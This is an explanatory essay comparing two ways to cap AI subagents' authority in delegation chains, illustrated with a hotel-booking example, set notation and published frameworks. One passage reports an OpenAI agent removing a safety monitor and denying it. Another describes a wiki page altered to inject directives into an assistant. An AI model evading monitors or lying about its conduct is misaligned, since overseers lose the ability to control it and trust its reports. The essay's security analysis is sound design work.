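# Limiting AI subagents: by the calling agent's authority or by the originating human's authorization

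## Chains of AI agents and two ways to limit a subagent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. A subagent is an AI agent that receives its task from another AI agent, known as its calling agent or caller. Subagents can call subagents of their own, so one person's request can start a delegation chain, which runs from that originating human through each agent in turn to the one that finally acts. Two possible limits on what the last agent may do are its caller's authority and whatever the originating human authorized.

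### Why agents call other agents

The usual reason for using a subagent is that a language model works from a limited stretch of text, its context window, which long tasks fill up. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for subagents in the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends using one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The subagent does the task in its own context window and returns a summary. It can also carry instructions for one specialty, run on a cheaper model, or have fewer tools than its caller, like a code reviewer that can read files but not change them. Another reason is speed; OpenAI recommends subagents for independent jobs, such as reviewing separate documents, and by default lets six of them run at once beside the agent that coordinates them.

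Chains in these products are still short. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation by default. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default of one layer for Codex, the company's coding agent, and advises users to keep it unless they specifically need more. But two layers are enough to raise the problem, because so little information is passed down the chain. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the caller can pass information to a subagent only through the prompt it writes, and the subagent sees none of the caller's conversation with the human. An agent two layers down therefore learns only what remains of the human's wishes after two agents have restated them.

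The subagent's direct boss is the agent that calls it, not the human. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that when one Claude instance directs others, it acts as an operator or user for each of them. An operator is otherwise a business deploying Claude, and a user is a person talking to it, but these roles depend on position in the conversation rather than on the kind of entity. The directing instance treats the subagents' reports as information, not as instructions it has to follow.

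### What a ceiling limits

A ceiling is the most a subagent is permitted to do based on the instructions it receives, which may be less than it is technically able to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether a given action is allowed under a given delegation. An agent can therefore hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request.

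The law, a service's own rules and the subagent's own judgment can also rule out an action that is well under the ceiling. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats the human's authorization as necessary but not sufficient for actions further down the chain. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the price of a deal. The retrieval agent can read the deal room, but a relevant memo is in a restricted committee workspace, and the analyst's request does not give the agent access to it.

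An agent's authority comes from two sources. One is the task grant, the authority it receives for the current task. Surapani and colleagues describe an explicit form, an "authorization envelope" that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of further delegation for one job. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents pass on, a grant has five parts: a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the operations allowed, where output may go, and how many times agents may hand the work on. One such grant lets an agent summarize confidential contracts and send the result only to the user or to internal systems.

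Standing authority is what an agent holds whether or not it has been given a task, such as a service account, a company card, or a key to a database. Surapani and colleagues argue that broad credentials issued in advance suit agents poorly, because agents cannot tell beforehand which tools a task will require. By contrast, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes default standing permissions for low-stakes, easily reversed tasks, based on factors such as organizational membership or a good reputation score, and reserves tighter, risk-dependent permissions for fields like healthcare. Either way, many agents will hold both kinds of authority, and the two need separate names.

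The same distinction applies to humans. Suppose Mara asks a planning agent to book her a hotel for up to 400 euros. She has the right to empty her savings account and buy a motorbike, but her request doesn't authorize the agent to do either. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, says that delegated authority is rarely equal to the delegator's own. Tallam goes further and argues that a system violates least privilege if each agent inherits the human's full authority. Least privilege is the security principle that a component should have only the authority its job requires.

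Mara's request is an easy case because it contains a number, but most requests don't. Surapani and colleagues point to instructions like "triage these tickets", which state a goal and leave a model to infer the boundaries. What the person authorized must then be interpreted before it can be enforced, and neither of the two rules below provides that interpretation.

### The two rules, in words and in symbols

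The caller ceiling: a subagent may do no more than its direct caller holds.

The origin ceiling: a subagent may do no more than the originating human authorized for this task.

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Number the chain from the human, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) does in its model of delegation security. Mara is 0, the planner is 1, the booking agent that the planner calls is 2, and the payment agent that the booking agent calls is 3. Then let

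- $A_0$ be the set of actions that the human authorized for this task,
- $G_i$ be the task grant of agent $i$,
- $H_i$ be everything agent $i$ holds, which is $G_i$ together with its standing authority, so that $G_i \subseteq H_i$,
- $X_i$ be the set of things agent $i$ does on the strength of its instructions.

An agent's authority in this sense includes what it may have others do as well as what it may do itself. For example, the booking agent can hold a grant of 400 euros without access to Mara's card.

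The origin ceiling is then

$$X_i \subseteq A_0 .$$

The caller ceiling turns out to be two rules, because "what the caller holds" has two readings. On the narrow reading it means what the caller holds for this task:

$$X_i \subseteq G_{i-1} .$$

On the broad reading it means everything the caller holds:

$$X_i \subseteq H_{i-1} .$$

The first agent's caller is the human, so $G_0 = A_0$, and $H_0$ is everything Mara has the right to do. On the narrow reading, the caller ceiling and the origin ceiling agree about the planner, and both cap the hotel at 400 euros. On the broad reading, the planner could spend Mara's savings, because that reading confuses what the caller may do with what the caller asked for, and it does so at every link in the chain.

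That sounds like a rule nobody would adopt, but a good deal of software behaves in roughly this way by default. When an agent built on OpenAI's platform creates subagents, they inherit its configured tools, along with the credentials for those tools. In Claude Code, a subagent whose definition lists no tools receives every tool available to subagents. If the main conversation runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, the subagent runs in that mode too, and Claude Code ignores a stricter mode in the subagent's own definition. Developers can narrow all this by hand, with a list of allowed tools or a read-only setting. (They can also widen it: Claude Code lets a subagent connect to tool servers that the main conversation cannot reach, so a specialist can hold more than its caller.)

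The default is defensible in a coding session on one person's laptop, where the main agent's permissions are close to what that person gave it for the job, so $G$ and $H$ are nearly the same. They differ more when an agent serves several customers or holds a company's credentials while working for an outsider.

Written rules can often be read narrowly or broadly. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing agents, one form of delegation confines the delegate to a subset of the actions or resources "permitted to the delegator", which could mean permitted for this task or permitted at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states the principle that agents cannot delegate beyond their current authority, which could mean their authority under the grant or under every account they can log in to. *DelegateGuard* explicitly uses the narrow reading, in which an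 agent derives each new grant from the grant it received.

### When the caller ceiling is enough

An agent narrows if it passes on the same authority it received, or less. If every agent in the chain narrows, so that $G_i \subseteq G_{i-1}$ for every grant, the narrow caller ceiling already keeps each subagent within the origin ceiling.

The proof is an induction along the chain. The claim is that $G_k \subseteq A_0$ for every $k$.

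1. For $k = 0$ it is true by definition, since $G_0 = A_0$.
2. Suppose it is true for some $k$, so that $G_k \subseteq A_0$. Whoever stands at position $k$ narrows when handing the task on, so $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k$. Put the two together and $G_{k+1} \subseteq A_0$.

So every grant in the chain lies within what the human authorized. The last agent, number $n$, obeys the narrow caller ceiling, so $X_n \subseteq G_{n-1} \subseteq A_0$, and the agent stays within the human's authorization even though it has never seen that authorization.

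Narrowing is popular with designers because local checks at each step add up to a guarantee about the whole chain. Several proposals build narrowing into the system so that no agent has to be trusted to do it. In *Bounded Agents*, the infrastructure computes each agent's scope as the overlap between its predecessor's scope and the agent's own role, so the result cannot be wider than either. In *AgentCap* (2026), signed tokens carry authority, and the system rejects any request for a wider token as malformed. *DelegateGuard* also requires the depth number to fall at each step, so the chain has to end. A grant of depth three, for example, allows at most three further delegations.

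However, the proof's use of $\subseteq$ requires that someone can tell which of two grants is smaller. *Overlaying Governance* explicitly requires a meaningful ordering of scopes for narrowing. Amounts in euros already have an order, and one can be built for software permissions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) ranks access to each of eight kinds of resource as none, read, write or admin, so one set of permissions is smaller than another if it ranks no higher on any of the eight. But suppose Mara had asked for somewhere quiet and the planner passed that on as "out of town". Some quiet hotels are in the center and some out-of-town hotels are beside a motorway, so neither set contains the other. The planner has replaced the request with a different one rather than narrowing it.

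The proof also covers only a single chain of agents. If the planner calls two booking agents and gives each 400 euros, every grant lies inside $A_0$, but Mara can still pay 800 euros in total. An origin ceiling that each agent applies only to its own actions allows the same overspending, so the problem doesn't favor either rule. A running total kept outside the agents would prevent this. The session budget in *Bounded Agents* is one example, and it covers cumulative effects and cost as well as the depth of delegation. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems.

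Authority can also lapse. If Mara cancels the trip, the chain of grants no longer authorizes anything, even if each grant stayed within the limits of the one before it. The check in *AgentCap* therefore requires every link and the original grant to be valid at the same time.

The converse of the result fails, because an agent can stay within what the human authorized and still break the narrow caller ceiling. Say the planner holds 400 euros but gives the booking agent only 250, to keep 150 in reserve for a second night. A payment of 300 euros is then within Mara's limit $A_0$ but exceeds the planner's limit $G_2$. A payment within Mara's limit also doesn't prove that each agent narrowed the authority it passed on. The booking agent could widen its 250 euros into a grant of 350 for the payment agent, and the payment would still be under 400.

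When every agent narrows the authority it passes on, the narrow caller ceiling is at least as strict as the origin ceiling. It is stricter whenever the last agent's caller was given less than the human authorized.

### Mara's hotel in four versions

The booking agent calls the payment agent, which moves the money. Each case involves a single payment, and the booking agent has standing authority only in the third. The figures are the most, in euros, that the payment agent may pay under each rule.

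| Case | Caller ceiling, narrow reading ($G_2$) | Caller ceiling, broad reading ($H_2$) | Origin ceiling ($A_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent passes on the limit faithfully | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The planner passes on only 250 | 250 | 250 | 400 |
| The booking agent also has a company account good for 5,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 400 |
| The planner misreports the limit as 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

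The choice of rule makes no difference in the first case, and many real tasks are presumably like it. An operator could easily run such a system for a long time without noticing which rule it follows.

In the second case, the planner's decision to keep back 150 euros limits the subagent under the caller ceiling but not under the origin ceiling. Whether that counts for or against the origin ceiling depends on why the planner kept the money back. If it was saving the 150 euros for the second night, a 400-euro payment would use up that money. If it underestimated room prices, the lower limit would prevent Mara's booking for no reason she would recognize.

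The two readings of "holds" give different results in the third case. The booking agent is entitled to draw on the company account, perhaps to pay hotel deposits. On the broad reading, a request from a customer with a 400-euro budget can therefore release 5,000 euros. The money at risk belongs to the company, which may never have heard of Mara.

In the fourth case, the planner has a limit of 400 euros but tells the booking agent it is 4,000, whether through a mistyped digit, a garbled summary or something worse. The booking agent passes the figure on without detecting the error. If the grant were carried in one of *AgentCap*'s tokens or governed by *DelegateGuard*'s rules, the attempt to widen it would fail immediately. But if the limit is only a phrase in a prompt, nothing stops it. The payment agent finds no discrepancy because the 4,000 in its instructions matches the 4,000 its caller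 was given.

Arguably, the booking agent's grant was never really 4,000, because the planner could not give away what it did not have. On that view, the narrow caller ceiling also yields 400, but the payment agent can no longer apply the rule by looking only at its caller. It has to find out what the planner held and, in a longer chain, what each earlier agent held, back to Mara. *AgentCap* does this when it checks a token, working from the last link to the first. Because the check now reaches the origin, the caller ceiling loses most of the simplicity that made it attractive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports looking beyond the caller with its principle that the output of an agent higher up is not proof of authorization. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for the general failure in which the permission that reaches a tool is broader, harder to trace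 or longer-lived than the one the human gave.

A designer can apply both limits at once and take the lower figure in each row, but that choice also needs reasons beyond the table. The rules differ on consent, accountability and knowledge. Mara consented to 400 euros for a hotel, but it is not obvious whether her consent extends to a payment agent she has never heard of, or whether it covers the planner's decision to allow only 250. Accountability matters because somebody has to answer for the 5,000 euros that leave the company's account because of her request. Knowledge matters because the origin ceiling has the right number in the fourth row, but a payment agent that has only ever seen "4,000" cannot apply it.

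## The case for limiting a subagent to what its caller holds

The case for limiting a subagent to its caller's authority starts from what the subagent can check. A payment agent that has only seen "4,000" cannot find out that Mara's limit was 400, but it can usually find out who is asking. An agent can follow a rule only if it can check the facts the rule refers to, and many subagents can check only their direct caller's authority.

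### What a subagent can check

Each message that reaches one of OpenAI's models has a role label, such as developer, user or tool. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public rules for model behavior, the application sets this label, not the model. The label therefore serves as simple authentication of who is giving the instructions, because an agent can't promote its own message by writing "this comes from the developer" in the text.

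A subagent has little evidence about what happened further up the chain. In the same edition, OpenAI concedes that a model reached through its programming interface cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Developers can use the user role to supply any data they want, and they can send any sequence of messages, including replies that no model wrote. Even if the booking agent's prompt contained a full transcript of Mara's conversation with the planner, the transcript would prove little, because whoever assembled the prompt could have invented both sides. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states more generally that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or which safeguards exist outside the model.

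The human also has trouble seeing subagents far down the chain. Anthropic acknowledges that subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that no longer forms a single visible thread. Mara and the payment agent can't see each other, but each agent between them can at least see its own caller and the agent it calls.

Checking locally also requires much less infrastructure. Say the planner runs on Mara's phone, the booking agent belongs to a travel site and the payment agent belongs to a bank. To apply the caller ceiling, the bank needs to confirm what authority the travel site's agent holds for this booking. The two companies presumably have a contract already, and they can agree on a format for that confirmation. To apply the origin ceiling, the bank has to recognize a grant that Mara issued through phone software from a company the bank has never dealt with.

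Shared standards for that are still at the proposal stage. Sato (2026), *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It addresses questions as basic as who is responsible for the outcome when several agents share a task, and under whose authority each agent made a change. The draft expires on December 30, 2026.

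This limit also protects Mara's privacy. The payment agent learns that there is a hotel bill of up to 400 euros, but not that she wanted to be near a particular clinic.

These points show that limiting a subagent to its caller's authority is practical, because an agent can apply that limit today with the information it has. They don't show that the limit is right. If reliable evidence of the human's original request became common and easy to get, most of this part of the case would no longer apply.

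### Why a caller may hold something back

A planner may give the booking agent only 250 euros because it wants to keep 150 for a second night. Callers often have reasons like this that the subagent doesn't know. One subagent's budget may depend on what another has already spent, or the caller may want one agent to draft an email and another to send it, so that something checks the text in between. If the human's authorization were the only limit, the booking agent could upset the plan of the only agent that sees the whole task.

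Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares an operator's unexplained instructions to those a manager gives a new employee. In one example, an airline instructs Claude, in its customer service application, not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. The instruction looks strange out of context, but a new employee would assume that the manager wanted to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators the same benefit of the doubt, but less of it the more potentially harmful an instruction is. If a calling agent stands in the operator's place, its unexplained limits deserve similar respect.

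The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the airline probably had a reason, while a planner may just have guessed wrong about hotel prices. But if the limit is too low, the booking usually fails and the booking agent asks for more, whereas money spent under too high a limit is gone. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it tells Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behavior than with instructions to be more conservative.

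Sometimes a limit that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. If the hotel holds the room only until noon, the subagent may lose it while asking for another 50 euros. A subagent still has good reason to accept its caller's lower limit by default, but the risk of delay is a good reason for designers to give it a quick way to ask for a higher one.

The last part of the case is the induction from the previous section, which shows that if every agent stays within the authority it receives, Mara's limit binds even a payment agent that has never heard of her. But callers must meet this condition when they write grants, just as subagents must when they act. A payment agent can obey its caller exactly and still overspend if the caller inflated the spending limit it passed on.

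### What Anthropic's constitution implies for a chain

The clearest published statement close to this limit is Anthropic's rule that a Claude instance directing others acts as operator or user (or both) for each of them. Those instances should therefore treat its messages like those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer" when it acts as operator, and like those of a relatively trusted adult member of the public when it acts as user. Anthropic counts what subagents report back only as information, like search results and documents, so the booking agent can't raise its own limit by reporting that the hotel costs 900 euros and telling the planner to authorize it.

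If the rule that assigns roles by position is read literally, the booking agent's operator or user is the planner, and Mara has no place in their conversation. She is closer to a third party, whose interests Claude should care about but whose instructions count only in the form the planner gives them. This is an odd result, and Anthropic may not have intended it for long chains. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic says it expects to provide more detailed guidance on settings that involve multiple models.

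The constitution also limits what operators can pass on. An operator may let users change Claude's behavior in ways that equal its own permissions but don't exceed them. Anthropic states this for operators and users, but it is easy to extend to a chain. Let $T_i$ be the trust that the next agent should place in instructions from party $i$, with Mara as party 0. Applying the rule at every hop gives

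$$T_{i+1} \leq T_i ,$$

so no agent's instructions can deserve more trust than Mara's did, however many agents have handled the request. Delegation cannot manufacture trust.

This is hard to reconcile with assigning roles by position. Suppose a travel company tells its planner that the company may waive cancellation insurance but customers may not. Mara, a customer, asks for a waiver, and the planner could put her request into the system prompt it writes for the booking agent. If roles depend on position, the request is now an operator's instruction and the booking agent should probably follow it, even though under the hop-by-hop rule it has only a customer's authority. The booking agent sees only the prompt, so it cannot tell that the instruction came from a customer. The planner knows this, so it has to refrain from sending the instruction. Extended this way, the rule is mostly a duty on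 callers, and subagents have little chance to enforce it.

The rule also wouldn't keep Mara's hotel under 400 euros. It concerns how far someone may change Claude's behavior, and it compares the user's permissions with everything the operator is allowed to do, not with what the operator needs for one job. That is close to the broad reading of the caller ceiling, which a chain could satisfy at every hop and still spend Mara's savings.

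A related problem arises when one agent relays a human's approval. Suppose the planner holds 400 euros and tells the booking agent that Mara has agreed to 600. The constitution covers a similar case. If text in a user's message claims, without verification, to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than user-level trust. By the same reasoning, a relayed approval carries no more authority than the agent relaying it has. A planner that held 600 euros could grant them without mentioning Mara, but this one holds 400, and reporting her approval doesn't let it grant more.

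By contrast, the booking agent can comply with a message that Mara now wants to stay under 300, because the planner could have set that limit itself. Similarly, in Anthropic's own example, if the operator's system prompt permits cursing but an unverified "operator" note in the user's message forbids it, Claude can follow the note.

This protects Mara from invented approvals, but it also blocks real ones. If she has agreed to 600 euros, the booking agent still can't act on her agreement until something other than the planner's word raises the planner's own authority.

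### Which ceiling the wording of OpenAI's Model Spec supports

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This layered arrangement is much like Anthropic's.

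Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition of the spec with the old one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition adds that the model should not get around restrictions or prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. Under this rule, an agent that may not delete a folder may not have a subagent delete it.

That is about half of the caller ceiling. The subagent still may not do what its caller is forbidden to do, but the duty falls on the caller, and it covers only prohibitions, not everything the caller lacks. For instance, the booking agent has no access to Mara's card, but it isn't evading a restriction when it asks the payment agent to charge the card, provided the booking agent's grant covers having the payment made. The note also applies equally to prohibitions from Mara and from the planner, so it doesn't settle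 which of them sets the ceiling.

The new emphasis on human intent gives more support to limiting a subagent by the originating human's authorization. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and wants the model to understand what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word. Mara is the only human in her chain, so a payment agent that followed this value would consider what she wanted as well as what the booking agent wrote.

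Having several agents guess at one person's wishes is dangerous, and OpenAI addresses a version of this problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model must not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If the planner suspects that Mara would pay 600 euros for a better room, it can suggest that to her, but it can't give 600 euros to its subagents as her limit.

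The October 2025 edition was more explicit about subagents. It required the assistant and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" covering which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, what it could spend or access, and when it had to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a $4,000 budget, use of the user's saved travel account and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for confirmation before booking anything.

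An assistant that delegated work had to ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, operated under the same scope and respected later changes, including requests to stop. Only the original user or developer could approve a change to the scope, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. Creating subagents required explicit authorization, and OpenAI listed it as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification.

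This wording supports the origin ceiling because it sets the limit at what the human agreed to at the start. The word "original" matters because a calling agent may take the user's place in a subagent's conversation. If the London assistant's booking agent told a payment agent that it could spend $6,000, the limit would still be $4,000. But OpenAI left enforcement to the callers, requiring each delegating agent to hold its own subagents to the agreed scope.

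"The same scope" probably means that the user's scope is an outer boundary, within which a planner can still limit a booking agent to $250 for one hotel. It could also mean that a caller may not hand down less than it received, but that seems unlikely because OpenAI also wanted to minimize the breadth and access of scopes.

One change since then may loosen the arrangement slightly. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. The 2025 edition included delegation to a subagent among the side effects to control. Mowshowitz also relays an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the move changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. But if an application puts a calling agent's prompt in the user role, the calling agent may also be able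 to switch off a default that users can switch off.

### How a caller's own authority leaks into the task

The clearest weakness of the caller ceiling is the broad reading, which makes the booking agent's company account available to anyone whose request passes through that agent. The problem is worst for agents that serve many people. For example, an online shop's support agent might be able to refund any order up to 1,000 euros. If a customer complains about a 30-euro kettle and the support agent calls a refund agent, the broad reading allows the refund agent to pay out up to 1,000 euros on that order or any other.

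Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A vague request is enough, or a cleverly written one from a customer who knows how the system works. (Security researchers call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy.)

The natural reply is to adopt the narrow reading, under which the refund agent may do only what the support agent has authority to do for this complaint. One of OpenAI's 2025 examples illustrates this. A developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's stated preferences, to use for style but not substance. The preferences include a particular sign-off phrase and whatever shipping discounts the customer wants. The correct response is to add the sign-off and refuse the free shipping, because the developer gave the preferences authority only over style, and their presence in the prompt gives them no further authority.

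In a real system, the refund agent also has to identify which part of its caller's authority a request draws on. The same service credential works for both the 30-euro refund and the 1,000-euro one, so something else has to record the limit for the task. OpenAI's 2025 edition suggested a semi-structured record with fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. A refund agent could compare the refund with the maximum cost and ignore everything else its caller is able to do.

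But somebody has to fill in the record. If the support agent does, the narrow reading depends on the caller to describe its own limit correctly. If the shop's platform fills it in from the customer's complaint, the refund agent is really checking the origin of the request.

Standing authority also has legitimate uses. The travel company may want its account to cover deposits on bookings like Mara's. Her request doesn't give anyone a right to the company's money, so a narrow reading would block the deposit. The company can solve this by adding its own grant, say 100 euros for this booking. The payment agent then works under grants from both Mara and the company. Since "what the caller holds for this task" now includes both, the caller ceiling needs a further rule for combining them.

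### How one bad link raises every later limit

When the planner turns 400 into 4,000, each later agent compares its instructions with those of the agent before it and finds nothing wrong. The longer the chain, the more chances there are for this. If each handover raises the limit by mistake with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ handovers does so is

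$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each handover has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 3 percent over three handovers, 10 percent over ten and 39 percent over fifty. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes. Today's chains are short, which keeps the chance of error low, but a later agent that checks only its caller cannot undo an earlier error.

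An agent might also misreport its authority, perhaps deliberately. Constantin notes that a week before the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This is only indirect evidence, because the agent made a false statement about its conduct, not its authority. But if a caller ceiling relies on agents' own statements about what they hold, those statements need to be true. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so it is risky to rely on the written rules alone to keep each agent in the chain honest.

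A subagent's own judgment can catch some bad instructions. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directives to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should notice that no IT department would normally want this, and ask the user to confirm before acting.

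The payment agent is in a worse position both to notice the error and to check it. A 4,000-euro hotel bill isn't suspicious, since many people spend that much on a week away. If the payment agent does ask for confirmation, it may only be able to ask the booking agent, which will repeat the wrong figure in good faith.

Defenders of the caller ceiling can reply that designers should secure every link. Tokens that no agent can widen would block the planner's 4,000. A grant can also include a time limit. OpenAI's 2025 edition required every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. A timer works without any further message from above, but a cancellation has to be passed down, and it may never arrive if the agent in the middle has crashed or finished its work. Sato raises this issue by asking whether revoking a coordinating agent's authorization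 immediately ends the authority of every subagent below it.

Securing every link is realistic when one company runs the whole chain, since its platform can issue the grants and reject any that add authority. It is much harder when the planner is on Mara's phone and the payment agent is at a bank. Local checking was attractive because the bank only had to deal with the travel site. Now the bank's safety also depends on the link between the phone and the travel site, which it can't inspect. The bank needs a common token format and some reason to trust whoever issued the tokens, which is the shared infrastructure the caller ceiling was supposed to avoid. Across company boundaries, the rule probably can't provide both simple local checks and a dependable limit for Mara.

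Perfect tokens won't help if the planner has changed Mara's "quiet" to "out of town". Mara will be the first to notice the mistake, when she tries to sleep, because every later agent can stay within its grant and no step in the caller ceiling compares the result with what she asked for.

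## The case for limiting a subagent to what the human authorized

The origin ceiling compares each action with what Mara authorized, on the argument that an agent's authority in a task is lent to it. The booking agent is acting for Mara, and it can spend her money because she lent it some authority, which covers only what she chose to lend. The authority to use the travel company's 5,000-euro account is also lent, but by someone other than Mara and for another purpose, so the agent can't use that account for her request.

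Several recent frameworks start from the same premise. *Overlaying Governance* requires agents to operate only with a delegation from a user. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines a task grant as part of the user's authority. An organization's policy can limit the grant further, and explicit approval from the user or a designated reviewer can expand it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) comes closest to stating the origin ceiling, since it holds that an agent further down the chain should get no more permission than the principal "intentionally granted". The word "intentionally" excludes both the savings Mara never offered and the company account an agent happened to have.

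An agent can get its authority from people even when no human seems to have lent it any. Somebody set up the program that backs up a company's files every night, for example, and the company decides which files it may touch. The premise only requires that authority come from someone with the right to give it, and being able to log in somewhere doesn't confer that right.

Software engineers faced this choice long before language models. In *From ABAC to ZBAC*, Karp, Haury and Davis (2009) considered a user who calls one service, which then calls a second, and asked whose credentials the second call should use. If the first service uses its own, the user can get things done that only the service is allowed to do. If it uses the user's, it can do anything the user is allowed to do at the second service, whether the user wants it or not. Often neither is right, because the service's credentials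 give a ceiling of $H_1$ and the user's give $H_0$, when the correct limit is $A_0$. Their solution is to pass along an explicit authorization for the job instead of anyone's credentials.

### Proof-of-Continuity, step by step

Gallo (2026) presents the most fully developed version of the origin ceiling in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a mathematical model of how authority should pass along a chain of programs.

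The model's basic unit is a privilege, a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and the thing it acts on, such as (read, Book). Each person $p$ has a set of privileges, $Priv(p)$. To make a request, the person selects some of them, and the selection becomes the origin context:

$$C_0 \subseteq Priv(p) .$$

In Gallo's example, Bob may both read and write a book but selects only the write privilege, so the task starts without permission to read. Mara's $Priv$ is everything she has the right to do, called $H_0$ above, and her $C_0$ is a hotel for up to 400 euros, called $A_0$ above. (The model also allows a role or a service account to be the origin. When a person starts the chain, its limit is the origin ceiling.)

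Each step $s_i$ in the chain then carries a context $C_i$, the authority that remains available at that point. A handover is valid if it meets two conditions. The new step must be a causal continuation of the previous one, which Gallo writes as $PoR$, for Proof of Relationship, and it must not carry more authority:

$$Valid(s_i, s_{i+1}) \iff PoR(s_i, s_{i+1}) \ \text{ and } \ C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i .$$

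The same induction as for narrowing shows that $C_n \subseteq C_0$ for a chain of any length, so no later step can validly use a privilege that was missing at the start. If the planner changes 400 euros to 4,000, the handover is invalid.

This model adds the causal link to plain narrowing. Suppose the booking agent is also working for Jonas, who authorized 900 euros for a hotel, and it tries to pay 700 euros for Mara's room. It holds a valid grant large enough for the payment, and every agent in Jonas's chain narrowed authority correctly. The payment is wrong only because Mara's request caused it, and comparing the amounts can't detect that.

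The link also works for agents that don't exist yet. A planner may finish its part before the platform has created the subagent that will continue the work, so it can't tie the grant to that subagent's identity or key. In Gallo's model, the planner instead emits a continuation, and whichever agent picks it up later must show that its step follows from the planner's.

The model doesn't cover cancellation. If Mara calls off her trip, Gallo leaves designers to choose whether the system blocks new steps, invalidates handovers that are under way, or cancels the whole chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent check, whenever it takes a privileged action, that its principal still approves the request, especially after delays and retries. With an origin ceiling, the agent can check Mara's grant directly, so a canceled booking can't go ahead just because an agent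 in the middle of the chain has crashed.

### Why a system cannot ignore where a request came from

Gallo's model is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates the problem with a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had its own authority to write in a system directory, which contained the billing file. A user who had no right to modify that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it because it couldn't keep its own authority separate from the user's.

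Gallo proves that no system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Origin-blind checks.** Whether an action is allowed depends only on whether the agent holds authority for it, and never on which request led to it.
- **Authority of one's own.** An agent may hold authority that is independent of the requests it handles.
- **Safety from confused deputies.** A request can't cause an agent to use authority that the request didn't carry.

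The booking agent and its company account show why.

1. The agent has authority of its own, the 5,000-euro account, while Mara's request carries 400 euros.
2. Mara's request leads the agent to pay 900 euros for a room. On another day, a manager at the travel company has it pay the same hotel 900 euros as a deposit. The agent, the account, the recipient and the amount are the same.
3. An origin-blind check must give both payments the same answer, because they differ only in the request behind them.
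4. If the answer is yes, Mara's request has released the company's money. If the answer is no, the agent can't pay the manager's deposit, so its authority over the account is useless.

An action is a triple $(o, r, \ell)$, where $\ell$ is its lineage, the chain of causes that led to it. An origin-blind policy $A$ satisfies $A(o, r, \ell) = A(o, r, \ell')$ for any two lineages $\ell$ and $\ell'$, so it can't permit one payment and refuse the other.

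A designer therefore has to give up one property. Gallo thinks it is impractical to forbid agents any authority of their own, because real services keep their own privileges, and unsafe to accept confused deputies. The remaining option is to give up origin-blind checks, which many existing systems have partly done by using one-time numbers, timestamps or tokens that are valid for only one recipient. *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)*, a set of slides by Gallo and Radesca (2026) from Nitro Agility, the company they co-founded, says that a token can prove that its holder has valid authority now, but not that the current step belongs to the same authorized execution.

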